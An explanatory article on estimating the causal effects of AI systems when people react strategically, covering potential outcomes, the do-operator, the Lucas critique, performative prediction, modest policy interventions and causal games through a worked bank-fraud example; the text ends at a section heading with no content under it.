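# Estimating an AI system's effects when other agents react strategically

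## What a causal estimate assumes about other agents

A causal estimate is a figure for how much an action changes an outcome, such as how many infections a vaccine prevents or how many sales a price cut adds. The estimate is correct only if certain conditions hold, and other people's actions can make some of them fail. The risk is acute when an artificial intelligence (AI) system screens job applicants, sets prices or blocks payments, because the people, firms and institutions affected can notice what the system does and change their behavior to serve their own aims. Such a change is a *strategic reaction*. An estimate that was sound before the reaction can mislead anyone who relies on it afterwards.

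An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. A *decision rule*, or policy, maps what the system observes to what it does. A bank that stops one suspicious payment intervenes on that payment. Adopting a decision rule, such as programming the bank's system to stop every payment of that type, is also an intervention, but a different one.

### Potential outcomes

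The usual definition of a causal effect compares two outcomes for the same unit, such as a person, a firm or a single payment. Unit i has outcome Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect on unit i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both, because a bank, for example, either blocks a payment or lets it through. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) explains that researchers therefore use other units as substitutes for the missing outcome. If they assign the treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups contain on average the same mix of units, and the difference between the two group means estimates the average effect.

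But Yᵢ(1) has a definite value only if unit i has a single outcome under treatment. The statistician Donald Rubin named this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts.

A causal estimate assumes, in part, that the treatment has the same effect however the unit came to receive it. Schwartz and colleagues imagine a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and records who loses weight. Unknown to the researcher, some ride over hills and others on the flat. A person who would lose weight on the hills but not on the flat has two possible outcomes under "cycling", so cycling has no single effect on that person.

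The other part is the no-interference assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect other units' outcomes. Without it, a unit's outcome can depend on which of the other units were treated as well as on its own treatment. Ten units can be treated or untreated in 1,024 combinations, so each unit may have 1,024 potential outcomes rather than the two in the simple notation.

### The do-operator

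A different notation starts from a model of the whole system, with one equation for each variable. To find out what happens if X is set to x, an analyst replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x, leaves the other equations unchanged, and solves the system. The do-operator stands for this replacement, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the resulting distribution of Y. Judea Pearl's *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014) traces the procedure to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1943 represented a government's control of national income by altering the one equation that determined income.

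Haavelmo's starting point was a pair of equations in which each variable affects the other:

y = ax + e₁
x = by + e₂

Let y be a bank's fraud losses and x the strictness of its checks, each measured from its average. Suppose a = −0.5, so that each unit of strictness cuts losses by half a unit, and b = 0.5, so that the bank tightens its checks by half a unit when losses rise by one. If the disturbances e₁ and e₂ are independent and equally variable, the regression slope of y on x is (a + b)/(1 + b²), which is zero, so a chart of past losses against past strictness would show no trend. Setting x by hand removes the second equation, and each added unit of strictness then cuts losses by half a unit. This altered model also links the two notations, since Pearl defines a unit's potential outcome as the model's solution for Y.

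A causal estimate depends on the assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations as they were. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, call this property modularity and note that do-calculus, the set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from other data, requires it. In their example, turning on a garden hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets it. They also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that in many real systems, no physically possible intervention affects only one mechanism. This is an obvious concern in systems full of people who watch the intervention and have a stake in it.

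### A block on marked payments

A hypothetical case shows how this goes wrong. Criminals send 100 fraudulent payments a week through a bank, and 80 of them carry a marker that the bank's AI system can detect. The bank blocks every marked payment for one week without announcing it, which stops 80 frauds. It then makes the block a standing rule. The fraudsters find out, and those behind 60 of the 80 marked payments drop the marker, so the block now stops 20 frauds a week.

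| Fraudulent payments per week | One unannounced week | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Carrying the marker | 80 | 20 |
| Stopped by the block | 80 | 20 |
| Gone through | 20 | 80 |

The first estimate was right. In the week it measured, all 100 payments would have gone through without the block and 20 went through with it, so the block stopped 80. The bank made no sampling or arithmetic error, and a second unannounced week, before anyone noticed the block, would have given 80 again. The mistake came later, when somebody used 80 as the estimated effect of a different intervention.

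The number of frauds stopped is the number attempted, times the share that carry the marker, times the share of marked payments that the block catches. That gives 100 × 0.8 × 1 = 80 in the unannounced week and 100 × 0.2 × 1 = 20 under the standing rule. The block is as effective as before, but the mechanism by which fraudsters decide how to disguise a payment has changed, and modularity requires that mechanism to stay the same. In the language of potential outcomes, "blocking marked payments" came in two versions, like the hilly and the flat ride. The no-interference assumption may also fail, because a fraudster whose payment is blocked on Monday may remove the marker from Tuesday's, making Tuesday's outcome depend on Monday's treatment.

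Dropping the marker leaves the payment just as fraudulent, so it is *gaming*, which means changing a measured feature without changing the outcome it was used to predict. For simplicity, the example fixes the number of attempts at 100, but real fraudsters might give up or try another bank.

### Autonomy

In 1944, Haavelmo used the word *autonomy* for a relation's ability to survive this sort of disturbance. The more of a system's conceivable structures a relation holds under, the more autonomous it is. His example was a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the relation would explain nothing about the engine, and it might fail if any working part of the car changed. It therefore has little autonomy, while the laws of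 friction and thermodynamics, which would still hold, have a great deal.

Most later writers speak of *invariance*, meaning that a relationship stays the same when a given variable or rule changes. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out that a relationship is invariant only with respect to some set of changes, so a claim that a coefficient is invariant must specify which changes it covers.

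Combining several relations produces what Haavelmo called a confluent relation, which is never more autonomous than the relations it combines and is usually less so. For example, "the block stops 80% of fraud" combines a fact about the bank's software (the block catches marked payments) with a fact about criminals' habits (80% of fraud carries the marker), and it may stop being true if either fact changes.

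His economic example shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. In a simple model, prices fall when banks hold the interest rate above the level that would balance saving and investment. But lending in excess of deposits pushes prices up, so if banks spend some years raising the rate whenever lending exceeds deposits, the records will show prices and interest rates rising together. If a government concluded from these records that higher rates raise prices, and ordered higher rates for that purpose, prices would fall instead.

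The equation itself does not show whether a relation is autonomous or confluent, and Haavelmo acknowledged that no formal method can separate the two. Someone has to know, or guess, how the system would behave if things were different. A long record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The marker might have identified 80 of every 100 frauds for ten years only because nobody blocked anything in that time.

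### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this line of thought on the large statistical models that governments were using to compare economic policies. Such a model has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables (tax rates, for example), e random shocks, and θ a list of coefficients. Analysts estimated θ from past data, fed in alternative paths for x, and compared the results. The comparison means something only if θ stays the same whichever path the government picks. Lucas's case against that runs as follows.

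1. The equations describe decision rules: how much households spend out of their income, how much firms invest at given prices and taxes.
2. People choose those rules with an eye to the future, so the best rule for them depends on what they expect, and that includes what they expect the government to do.
3. A new policy, once people understand it, changes what they have reason to expect.
4. So their decision rules change, and coefficients estimated under the old policy need not hold under the new one.

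He proposed writing θ(λ) in place of θ, where λ stands for the rule that the government follows. A change of rule then affects outcomes through both the policy variables and the coefficients. In the fraud case, λ is either "one unannounced week" or "standing rule". The coefficient is the share of fraud that carries the marker, which is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

Lucas worded his conclusion more strongly than step 4, writing that "any change in policy" will systematically alter the structure of these models. The premises support only a weaker claim, that behaviour will shift if the policy bears on a decision and the people making that decision come to see that the policy has changed. Macroeconomists since have relied on both conditions. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the whole issue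 is whether people perceive a disturbance within a stable regime or a change that alters their own decision rules. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper, Christopher Sims and Tao Zha that some policy changes are so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) stresses that whether the critique matters in a particular body of data is an empirical question.

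The argument also doesn't determine the size of the shift, or even its direction. Lucas had to work through examples to estimate sizes. One was a tax credit for investment, whose effects Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated by assuming that firms regard every change in the credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to invest before it does. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would raise firms' desired capital about seven times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implies. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the multiple was about 4.5. These figures are rough and depend on his simplification that firms adjust fully within a year. Still, the firms' reaction strengthens the policy, unlike the fraudsters' reaction, which weakens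 the block. At the other extreme, if a policy randomly adds to and deducts from people's income by amounts that average out to zero, the old equation still predicts average consumption correctly and is wrong only about its variability.

A common complaint is that this reasoning credits ordinary people with an economist's foresight. A blog post, *The Lucas Critique*, argues that people may not foresee what an analyst can, and that markets sometimes reward them for failing to. For example, the owner of an asset that has risen in price will sell it for more by sincerely believing, and persuading others, that it will rise further. Lucas had denied attributing such foresight to people. He claimed that an outsider can predict people's responses only when the outsider and the people share a view of what the policy is. The general worry also requires very little foresight. *The Importance of Social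 and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) observes that a policy can change behaviour by routes other than expectations. A fraudster whose payments keep bouncing, for instance, can try something else.

Pearl argues that if an action meant to change X also changes other things, the analyst should ask about do(I), where I is the whole action with its side effects, rather than do(X = x). On this view, the bank asked about do(block marked payments this week) when it wanted to know about do(adopt a standing block). The logic is sound, and it means the first estimate correctly answered the question the bank asked. But it does not produce the 20, which requires an equation for how fraudsters choose whether to use the marker. Data from a week in which none of them reacted cannot show how they would.

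### Failures that involve no strategy

Estimates also go wrong when nobody is reacting to anything, and the remedies differ, so the cases are worth keeping apart.

*Confounding* means that another factor drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. Lange and Kording give the example of students who spend the least time on problem sets and tend to get the highest grades. Aptitude explains both, so a struggling student would not gain by studying less. A confounded estimate is wrong even for the period it covers, whereas the bank's figure of 80 was right for its week.

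*Drift* is any change over time in the distribution of the data, and its cause may lie wholly outside the system under study. A jump in energy prices, an example from *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, changes the conditions in which households and firms make decisions, regardless of what the government has done. The fraud figures could also drift. If a popular payment app released an update that removed the marker, the count of marked frauds might fall from 80 to 20 without any fraudster reacting to the block. The weekly totals would be the same as if fraudsters had reacted.

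*Interference* does not require strategy either. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the example of influenza, where immunising some people affects others because those who do not catch the virus cannot pass it on. An unvaccinated neighbour benefits without reacting to the vaccination campaign at all. Strategic reactions often cause interference, as with the payments on Monday and Tuesday, but finding interference does not show that anyone reacted strategically.

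### Predictions that change what they predict

An AI system that only publishes forecasts can still intervene in what it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made successful economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it was about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins from his argument and gives everyday examples of the effect in both directions. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction is *self-fulfilling*. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up, so the prediction is *self-defeating*. The sociologist Robert Merton, in a definition quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations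 in economy and finance* (2024), reserved "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it evokes. His famous example was a bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is failing and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

Morgenstern was too pessimistic. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a public forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still come true. Let ŷ be the published forecast of congestion on a road, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(ŷ) the congestion that results. If R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, a forecast of 0 leads to congestion of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 deters enough drivers to reduce congestion to 0.32, and a forecast of 0.5 comes true. At least one forecast will come true if R is continuous and its values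 stay between 0 and 1, but finding it requires knowing how drivers react. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction when a model makes predictions about many individuals at once and those predictions affect their own outcomes.

A prediction that comes true may still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to cut back on radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its predictions on tumour growth, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. Fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helped. Their survival gets worse, which widens the gap between them and patients with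 slow-growing tumours, and the model scores better than before at telling the two groups apart. Nobody in this example behaves strategically, since the doctors are only following a rule.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The marker identified 80 out of 100 frauds as long as nothing the fraudsters cared about depended on it.

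## Choosing which effect to estimate

In the fraud example, 80 and 20 are both correct answers to how many frauds the block stops in a week, because the question leaves out details that determine which one applies. "The effect of the AI system" is ambiguous in the same way. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to measure its *estimand*. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a complete estimand specifies the population, the treatment, what the treatment is compared with, the outcome and any variables the effect is conditional on. For example, the treatment could be offering a tool or using it. A hospital deciding whether to offer its doctors an AI tool needs the effect of the offer, which can be much smaller than the effect of use because some doctors may ignore the tool. Researchers who don't specify the estimand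 in advance can switch from one effect to another after seeing the data, and so find an effect where there is none.

When other people can react, the analyst also has to choose whether to estimate the effect of a single action or a standing rule, applied to a few units or all of them, and before or after others adapt.

### One action or a standing rule

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, make this distinction for AI agents that carry out long tasks. In their example, a customer-service agent proposes to cancel an order, and a reviewer can check the proposal before it goes through. Let h be everything on record at that moment, π the rule that governs later checks, and Y the outcome of the task (1 for success, 0 for failure). The effect of checking this one proposal is the average difference

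E[Y(check now, then π) − Y(no check now, then π) | h]

The gain from a rule π is V(π) − V(π₀), where V(π) is the average outcome when every decision follows π from the start and π₀ is the rule of never checking.

The effects of single checks do not generally add up to the gain from the rule, because each check changes what happens later. Suppose a task fails unless somebody checks at least one of two proposals. Either check alone turns a failure into a success, so each has an effect of 1. These effects sum to 2, but a rule of checking both gains only one success.

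Sawarni and colleagues assume that intervening in one run of the agent has no effect on other runs. That assumption fails if fraudsters learn from a blocked payment. Suppose they take four weeks to discover the standing block, after which the number of frauds it stops each week drops from 80 to 20. Over a year the block stops 4 × 80 + 48 × 20 = 1,280 frauds, or about 25 a week. Multiplying the one-week figure by 52 gives 4,160. The effect of a standing rule therefore also depends on the period it covers.

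### A few units or all of them

Write Yᵢ(w, W₋ᵢ) for unit i's outcome when its own treatment is w and everyone else's treatments are W₋ᵢ. Two averages over the units are then easy to confuse:

- the own-treatment effect, the average of Yᵢ(1, W₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, W₋ᵢ)
- the global effect, the average of Yᵢ(everyone treated) − Yᵢ(no one treated)

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) shows that an ordinary randomized trial in a market recovers only the own-treatment effect. It adds a spillover effect, the effect of treating one unit on all the others. The sum of the two effects is the effect of treating a slightly larger share of the units, so it suits a decision to extend a rollout a little. The global effect suits a decision to treat everybody. If there is no interference, the own-treatment effect, the sum and the global effect are equal.

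To extend the fraud example to partial coverage, suppose the bank blocks marked payments on a random half of its accounts. Each half would normally receive 50 frauds, 40 of them marked. If fraudsters redirect 30 of the 40 marked frauds to accounts without the block, 10 frauds get through on the protected half and 80 on the other. Comparing the halves overstates the benefit, because they differ by 70 frauds while the bank's total has fallen only from 100 to 90.

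Spillovers can harm people as well as help them, so the own-treatment effect isn't always a cautious estimate of the total effect. Studies of COVID-19 vaccination often assumed that spillovers could only help. They multiplied the protection each vaccinated person gained by the number vaccinated and treated the result as a lower bound on the deaths averted. In *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) simulated epidemics in which that bound fails, for instance because the infection becomes deadlier over time. A vaccination campaign that delays some infections until then can leave some unvaccinated people worse off.

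### Before or after others adapt

Most trials of AI assistance ignore adaptation. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that advise human decision-makers and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior as they got used to the advice. They define the missing effects by writing each person's history as a string of ones (advice shown) and zeros (advice hidden), ending with the current decision:

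- immediate effect: Y(0, …, 0, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 0)
- habituation effect: Y(1, …, 1, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 1)
- global effect: Y(1, …, 1, 1) − Y(0, …, 0, 0)

The global effect is the sum of the other two. It compares treating all of one person's decisions with treating none of them, whereas Munro and colleagues' global effect makes this comparison across units.

The fraud example gives values for all three effects if each digit stands for a week with or without the block and Y is the number of frauds stopped in the latest week. A surprise block after many weeks without one stops 80 frauds, so the immediate effect is 80. A long-standing block stops 20, so the global effect is 20, and the habituation effect is the difference, −60. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, Y(1, …, 1, 0) − Y(0, …, 0, 0), to show whether doctors who lose a tool do worse than doctors who never had it. In the fraud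 example it is zero, because all 100 frauds go through once the bank lifts the block, just as they would if the block had never existed.

Coverage and adaptation often go together, because people may not bother to adapt to a system that few of them encounter. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, compare the effect measured in a partial rollout with the effect of a full launch after users and content creators have adjusted. The latter is an *equilibrium effect*, meaning the effect of a rule once everyone affected has adjusted to it and to one another. In one of their cases, a new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests before launch but had a positive effect afterwards. They give no figures, but suggest as a plausible explanation that creators had by then redesigned their images to suit the format. Unlike in the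 fraud example, the estimate made before adaptation was too low.

### Modest policy interventions

Sometimes an analyst has only data from before anyone adapted and wants to know whether those data are enough. Central banks often face this problem. Their models describe how the economy responded to past interest rates, but Lucas had argued that such responses can change when policy does. Leeper and Zha proposed a way to judge when that risk is small in *Modest policy interventions* (2003).

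In their model, the central bank follows one of two standing rules for the growth of the money supply and occasionally switches. The public can't see which rule is in force. People observe money growth month by month and use Bayes' theorem to update the probability they give each rule. An unusual action by the central bank then has two kinds of effect. The *direct effect* is the change in the forecast if everyone goes on believing in the old rule. The *expectations-formation effect* is the further change that occurs because people come to suspect a new rule:

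total effect = direct effect + expectations-formation effect

If the fraudsters react because their belief about the bank's rule has changed, the standing block has a direct effect of 80, an expectations-formation effect of −60 and a total effect of 20. Many writers also use "direct effect" for a different quantity, the own-treatment effect described in the discussion of coverage above.

An analyst whose data all come from one rule can calculate only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha's idea was to check whether that effect is unusually large by the standards of the past. If it is not, people have little reason to think the rule has changed. Let εₜ be the surprise in period t, meaning the gap between what the central bank does and what its usual rule implies, in standard deviations of past surprises. Let Cₛ be the change in an outcome s periods after a surprise of one standard deviation. After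 K periods the direct effect is

η = C₀ε_K + C₁ε_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}ε₁

and the modesty statistic is

η* = η / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

The denominator is the standard deviation η would have if the surprises were the usual random ones. So under the old rule, η* has a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±2 only about 5% of the time. An intervention is *modest* if η* stays well within that range.

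Suppose a bank has always varied, somewhat at random, the share of payments it checks by hand, and a surprise increase of one standard deviation cuts fraud losses by $2,000 that week, $2,000 the next week and $1,000 the week after. The bank is considering two plans with the same total surprise. One adds 1.5 standard deviations in each of three weeks, and the other adds all 4.5 in the first week. In week 3, the steady plan has a direct effect of (2 + 2 + 1) × 1.5 = 7.5 thousand dollars, and the denominator is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so η* is 2.5.

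| Week | η*, steady plan | η*, one-week burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The burst is glaring at first and unremarkable by week 3, while the steady plan becomes harder to explain away as time passes.

Leeper and Zha's simulations follow the same pattern. The model economy had two possible rules, with average money growth of 3% and 13% a year, and the public began 98% sure that the low-growth rule was in force. A surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation in each of 48 months reduced that confidence to 4%. The direct effect on output was then 3.45 standard deviations, but the expectations-formation effect of −3.50 cancelled it. A surprise of eight standard deviations in each of four months, the same in total, convinced people almost at once that the rule had changed, but they returned to their earlier belief when the surprises stopped. Four years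 after the start, the expectations-formation effect on output was only −0.17.

A high score is a reason to suspect a reaction, but it doesn't prove one. When the simulation used two similar rules, the long run of small surprises still scored 3.32 for output, but the expectations-formation effect was −0.06. A low score can also mislead, because a small push may be enough to change people's behavior if they were already unsure which rule was in force.

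For the United States, Leeper and Zha asked what a model would have forecast for the Federal Reserve in September 1990, when its main interest rate was 8.20%. The usual rule would have lowered the rate as conditions changed, so holding it there for four years required larger and larger surprises. For that policy, η* was −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment, so the model's forecast deserved little trust. Raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the next three months gave η* values of only −0.69, −1.49 and 0.04. This modest intervention still raised the forecast probability of a recession in 1991 to 53%, compared with 27% under the path the Fed actually took.

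Those scores apply at a horizon of four years. In the month when the October surprise of 2.3 standard deviations first affects an outcome, the formula gives a score of about 2.3, so a policymaker concerned with the next few months would have had less reason for confidence. Also, nobody could check what the public would have believed under a policy the Fed never tried. More than a decade later, Leeper said in an interview (Haltom 2015, *Eric Leeper*) that economists still did not know much about how far policy can depart from a rule before people change their beliefs about the rule.

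### Whether the idea carries over to an AI system

The statistic needs a history of varied actions, and many AI systems have none. If a bank's software has always applied the same threshold, past surprises have a standard deviation of zero and η* is undefined. It is also undefined for the one-week block, because the bank had never blocked marked payments before. A system that varies its actions at random builds up the needed history, as in Sawarni and colleagues' trials, which randomized whether each proposal was checked.

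The people watching must also judge by that history. Leeper and Zha's public sees every month's money growth and knows what both rules look like, but a fraudster sees only his own payments. Five blocks in a row may convince him that the rule has changed even if the bank's overall blocking rate has barely changed. The statistic should therefore use the actions that a given observer can see. Some observers may not weigh the past at all. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) models people who receive a noisy signal of a scoring rule. Its Bayesian agents combine the signal with their earlier beliefs, much like Leeper and Zha's public, but its naive agents take the signal at face value, so even a small change in it can alter what they do.

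Publishing a rule weakens the argument further, because people can then change their beliefs before the system has done anything. The test can still help with some announcements. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, applies it to central banks' promises about future interest rates, and simulates only promises that are unlikely to change beliefs about how the bank conducts policy. The test doesn't help when an AI developer publishes a replacement rule, because the announcement tells everyone that the old rule is gone. Publication is also a treatment in its own right, since the same rule can have different effects depending on whether people know it or have to guess it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes one measure of this, the "price of opacity", which is the difference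 in prediction error between people responding to a fully visible rule and people responding to an opaque one.

When many copies of a system act alike, small surprises can add up to a large one. Suppose 100 banks use the same software, their past surprises were independent, and an update makes each bank stricter by half a standard deviation. That change is ordinary for any one bank. But measured in units of one bank's standard deviation, the total shifts by 50, while its usual standard deviation is √100 = 10, so a fraudster who deals with all the banks sees a surprise of five standard deviations. If the banks had always moved together, the total's standard deviation would be 100, and the same update would be a surprise of only 0.5 standard deviations.

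Small surprises also add up when they persist. For an outcome that accumulates, such as total losses since the start of the year, a surprise of 0.2 standard deviations a week reaches a score of 2 after 100 weeks. A permanent launch is meant to persist. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* runs into this problem when choosing US interest rates for 2006 and 2007, because its recommended path would have had to surprise people by large amounts for several quarters in a row. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* suggests reporting the size and persistence of such surprises alongside the forecast, which would be equally useful for an AI system. The modesty argument can support a brief trial of a slightly stricter threshold, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a launch.

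### Matching the effect to the decision

| Decision | Effect to estimate | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Block marked payments for one unannounced week | One action, before anyone adapts | 80 stopped |
| Extend a partial rollout slightly | Own-treatment effect plus spillovers | Depends on where fraudsters go |
| Make the block permanent | Standing rule on all payments, after adaptation | 20 stopped a week |
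| Suspend a long-standing block for one week | One week without it, after adaptation | 20 more go through |
| Choose between two published rules | Difference between the rules, each after people adapt to it | Depends on the other rule |

Choosing between two published rules requires a separate prediction of how people will adapt to each one, but not an estimate of what would happen with no AI system. Suppose the bank's alternative is to hold every first payment to a new recipient for a day, which stops 50 frauds a week at first and 40 once fraudsters know about it. The block stops more frauds than the delay in unannounced one-week tests (80 versus 50) but fewer as a published rule (20 versus 40).

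## Listing who can react and to what

The first step in predicting how people will adapt to a rule is to list who might adapt. The list shows which equations in a causal model are likely to change. In the fraud example, the share of marked payments that the block catches depends on the bank's own software. But criminals choose how many frauds to attempt and how many of them carry the marker, so both numbers can change whenever the bank changes its rule.

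The same check works for a larger model:

1. Write down every variable the estimate depends on and what determines it.
2. Beside each variable, name whoever chooses it. If nobody does, because it depends on physics or on software that no one will rewrite in the period of interest, treat its equation as fixed.
3. For each agent named, record what they want, what they can observe, what they can change, what the change would cost them and how fast they could make it.
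4. Flag an agent if the new rule would make a different choice better for them and they have some way of finding that out.
5. Treat each flagged reaction as a change of rule in its own right and go through the list again. Stop when a pass adds nothing.

Suppose some honest payments also carry the marker, because certain shops' checkout software adds it. A standing block then affects at least four groups.

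| Agent | Wants | Can observe | Can change | Cost of changing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | Stolen money | Which of their own payments go through | The marker, the size of payments, the bank they target | Low: some new scripts | Weeks |
| Merchants | Completed sales | Declined orders and complaints | Checkout software, choice of payment firm | Moderate: engineering work, new contracts | Months |
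| Rival payment firms | Merchants' business, low fraud losses | Merchants switching, fraud arriving from elsewhere | Their own checks and fees | Moderate: stricter checks lose sales | Weeks for checks, months for fees |
| Regulator | Less fraud overall, fair access to payments | Banks' reports, customers' complaints | Refund rules, limits on blocking | High: consultation and legal work | A year or more |

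The speeds help decide which reactions an estimate has to include. A forecast for the first two months can treat merchants and the regulator as fixed, but not the fraudsters, while a forecast for the next two years can't safely treat anyone as fixed. Some reactions would help the bank. For instance, if shops rewrite their checkout software to drop the marker, the block will stop fewer honest payments. Step 5 is needed because rivals may tighten their own checks when fraud moves to them, which sends some of the fraud back.

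A rough idea of how hard it is for each group to react is enough to decide who belongs on the list, but predicting how much they will react takes actual estimates. Splitting a row is worthwhile when some members of a group can react much more easily than others. In the UK home insurance market, firms attract customers with a low price in the first year and raise it at renewal. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models this with "savvy" customers who find it easy to switch, "inert" customers who don't, and firms that cannot tell which is which. A single row for "customers" would hide the inert ones, who end up paying more. The fraudsters may need splitting too. Those behind 60 of the 80 marked payments dropped the marker and the rest kept it, perhaps because it was harder for them to remove.

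### Causal games

Hammond and colleagues use a *causal game* to represent how the agents' choices depend on one another, which a table does not show. A causal game is a causal model in which some of the variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. The modeller supplies an equation for every variable except the decisions, and each agent chooses a decision rule for its own decisions.

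For a single fraudulent payment, the fraudster decides whether to leave the marker on. An arrow runs from the marker to the bank's decision, because the bank's system checks for the marker before deciding whether to block the payment. A second arrow runs from the bank's decision to whether the money arrives, and a third runs from there to the fraudster's payoff. A fourth runs directly from the marker to the payoff, because removing the marker takes work.

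The bank's estimate went wrong because fraudsters react to the bank's rule, and this graph omits that reaction. A fraudster picks a disguise before the bank acts on the payment, so the choice depends on the bank's rule and not on whether the bank blocks that payment. A *mechanised* graph includes the rule by giving every variable an extra parent. For a decision, this parent is the agent's decision rule. For any other variable, it is the set of parameters in the variable's equation. Decision rules are now variables, so arrows can run into them, and the important one here runs from the bank's rule to the fraudsters' rule.

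Such an arrow belongs in the graph only if changing the rule or parameter at its tail, with all the others held fixed, could change the agent's best rule. Fraudsters care how the bank treats marked payments, but once they know that, the fines the bank pays to its regulator make no difference to them. A new fine can still affect them by changing the bank's rule, but an analyst who holds that rule fixed can ignore the fine when modelling the fraudsters.

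The modeller also has to assume how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues mostly assume that each agent plays a best response to the others, though their framework allows for agents who settle for a good enough result. They also assume that everyone knows the game's parameters, which is a lot to expect of a fraudster who sees only his own payments.

### Before or after the others choose

An analyst can intervene in a mechanised graph at two levels, and in the fraud example one gives 80 and the other 20.

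The analyst represents the unannounced week by changing the bank's *decision* so that it blocks every marked payment. This removes the arrow from the bank's rule to its decision. The arrow from the bank's rule to the fraudsters' rule stays, so the fraudsters still respond to the old rule, which let marked payments through. They continue to mark 80 of every 100 frauds, and the bank blocks those 80.

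The analyst represents the standing block by changing the bank's *rule*. One arrow carries the change to the bank's decision, and another carries it to the fraudsters' rule. The fraudsters choose again, the number of marked frauds falls to 20, and the block stops 20.

Hammond and colleagues call the change of decision a post-policy intervention, because it comes after the other agents have settled on their policies, and they call the change of rule a pre-policy intervention. The distinction depends on what the agents know rather than on when the change takes effect. A block that has run for a year is still post-policy if no fraudster has noticed it, while a block that the bank has announced for next month is already pre-policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. If the bank reports its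 block to the regulator weeks before any fraudster finds out, an estimate for those weeks should let the regulator respond but keep the fraudsters' rule unchanged.

Whether the other agents know about a change can reverse the sign of its effect. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. University costs a hard-working student 1 and a lazy student 2, and a job is worth 5. A firm's automated hiring system has access to a worker's education but not their temperament. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates, so everyone goes to university and the average worker ends up with 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

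Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university and keeps the other half out. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates. The graduates average 3.5 and the others get nothing, so workers' average payoff falls by half, to 1.75. If the firm does know, it can't infer anything about a worker from a missing degree. Making an offer to a random worker gains the firm 0.5 on average and rejecting one loses it 0.5, so it hires everybody. Workers' average payoff is then 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, which is higher than without the lottery.

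The game has other equilibria, and a causal game gives an answer for each. If somebody sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on how the firm was already treating graduates. Predicting a single effect therefore requires an argument for why one equilibrium describes the world rather than another.

### Finding agents by experiment

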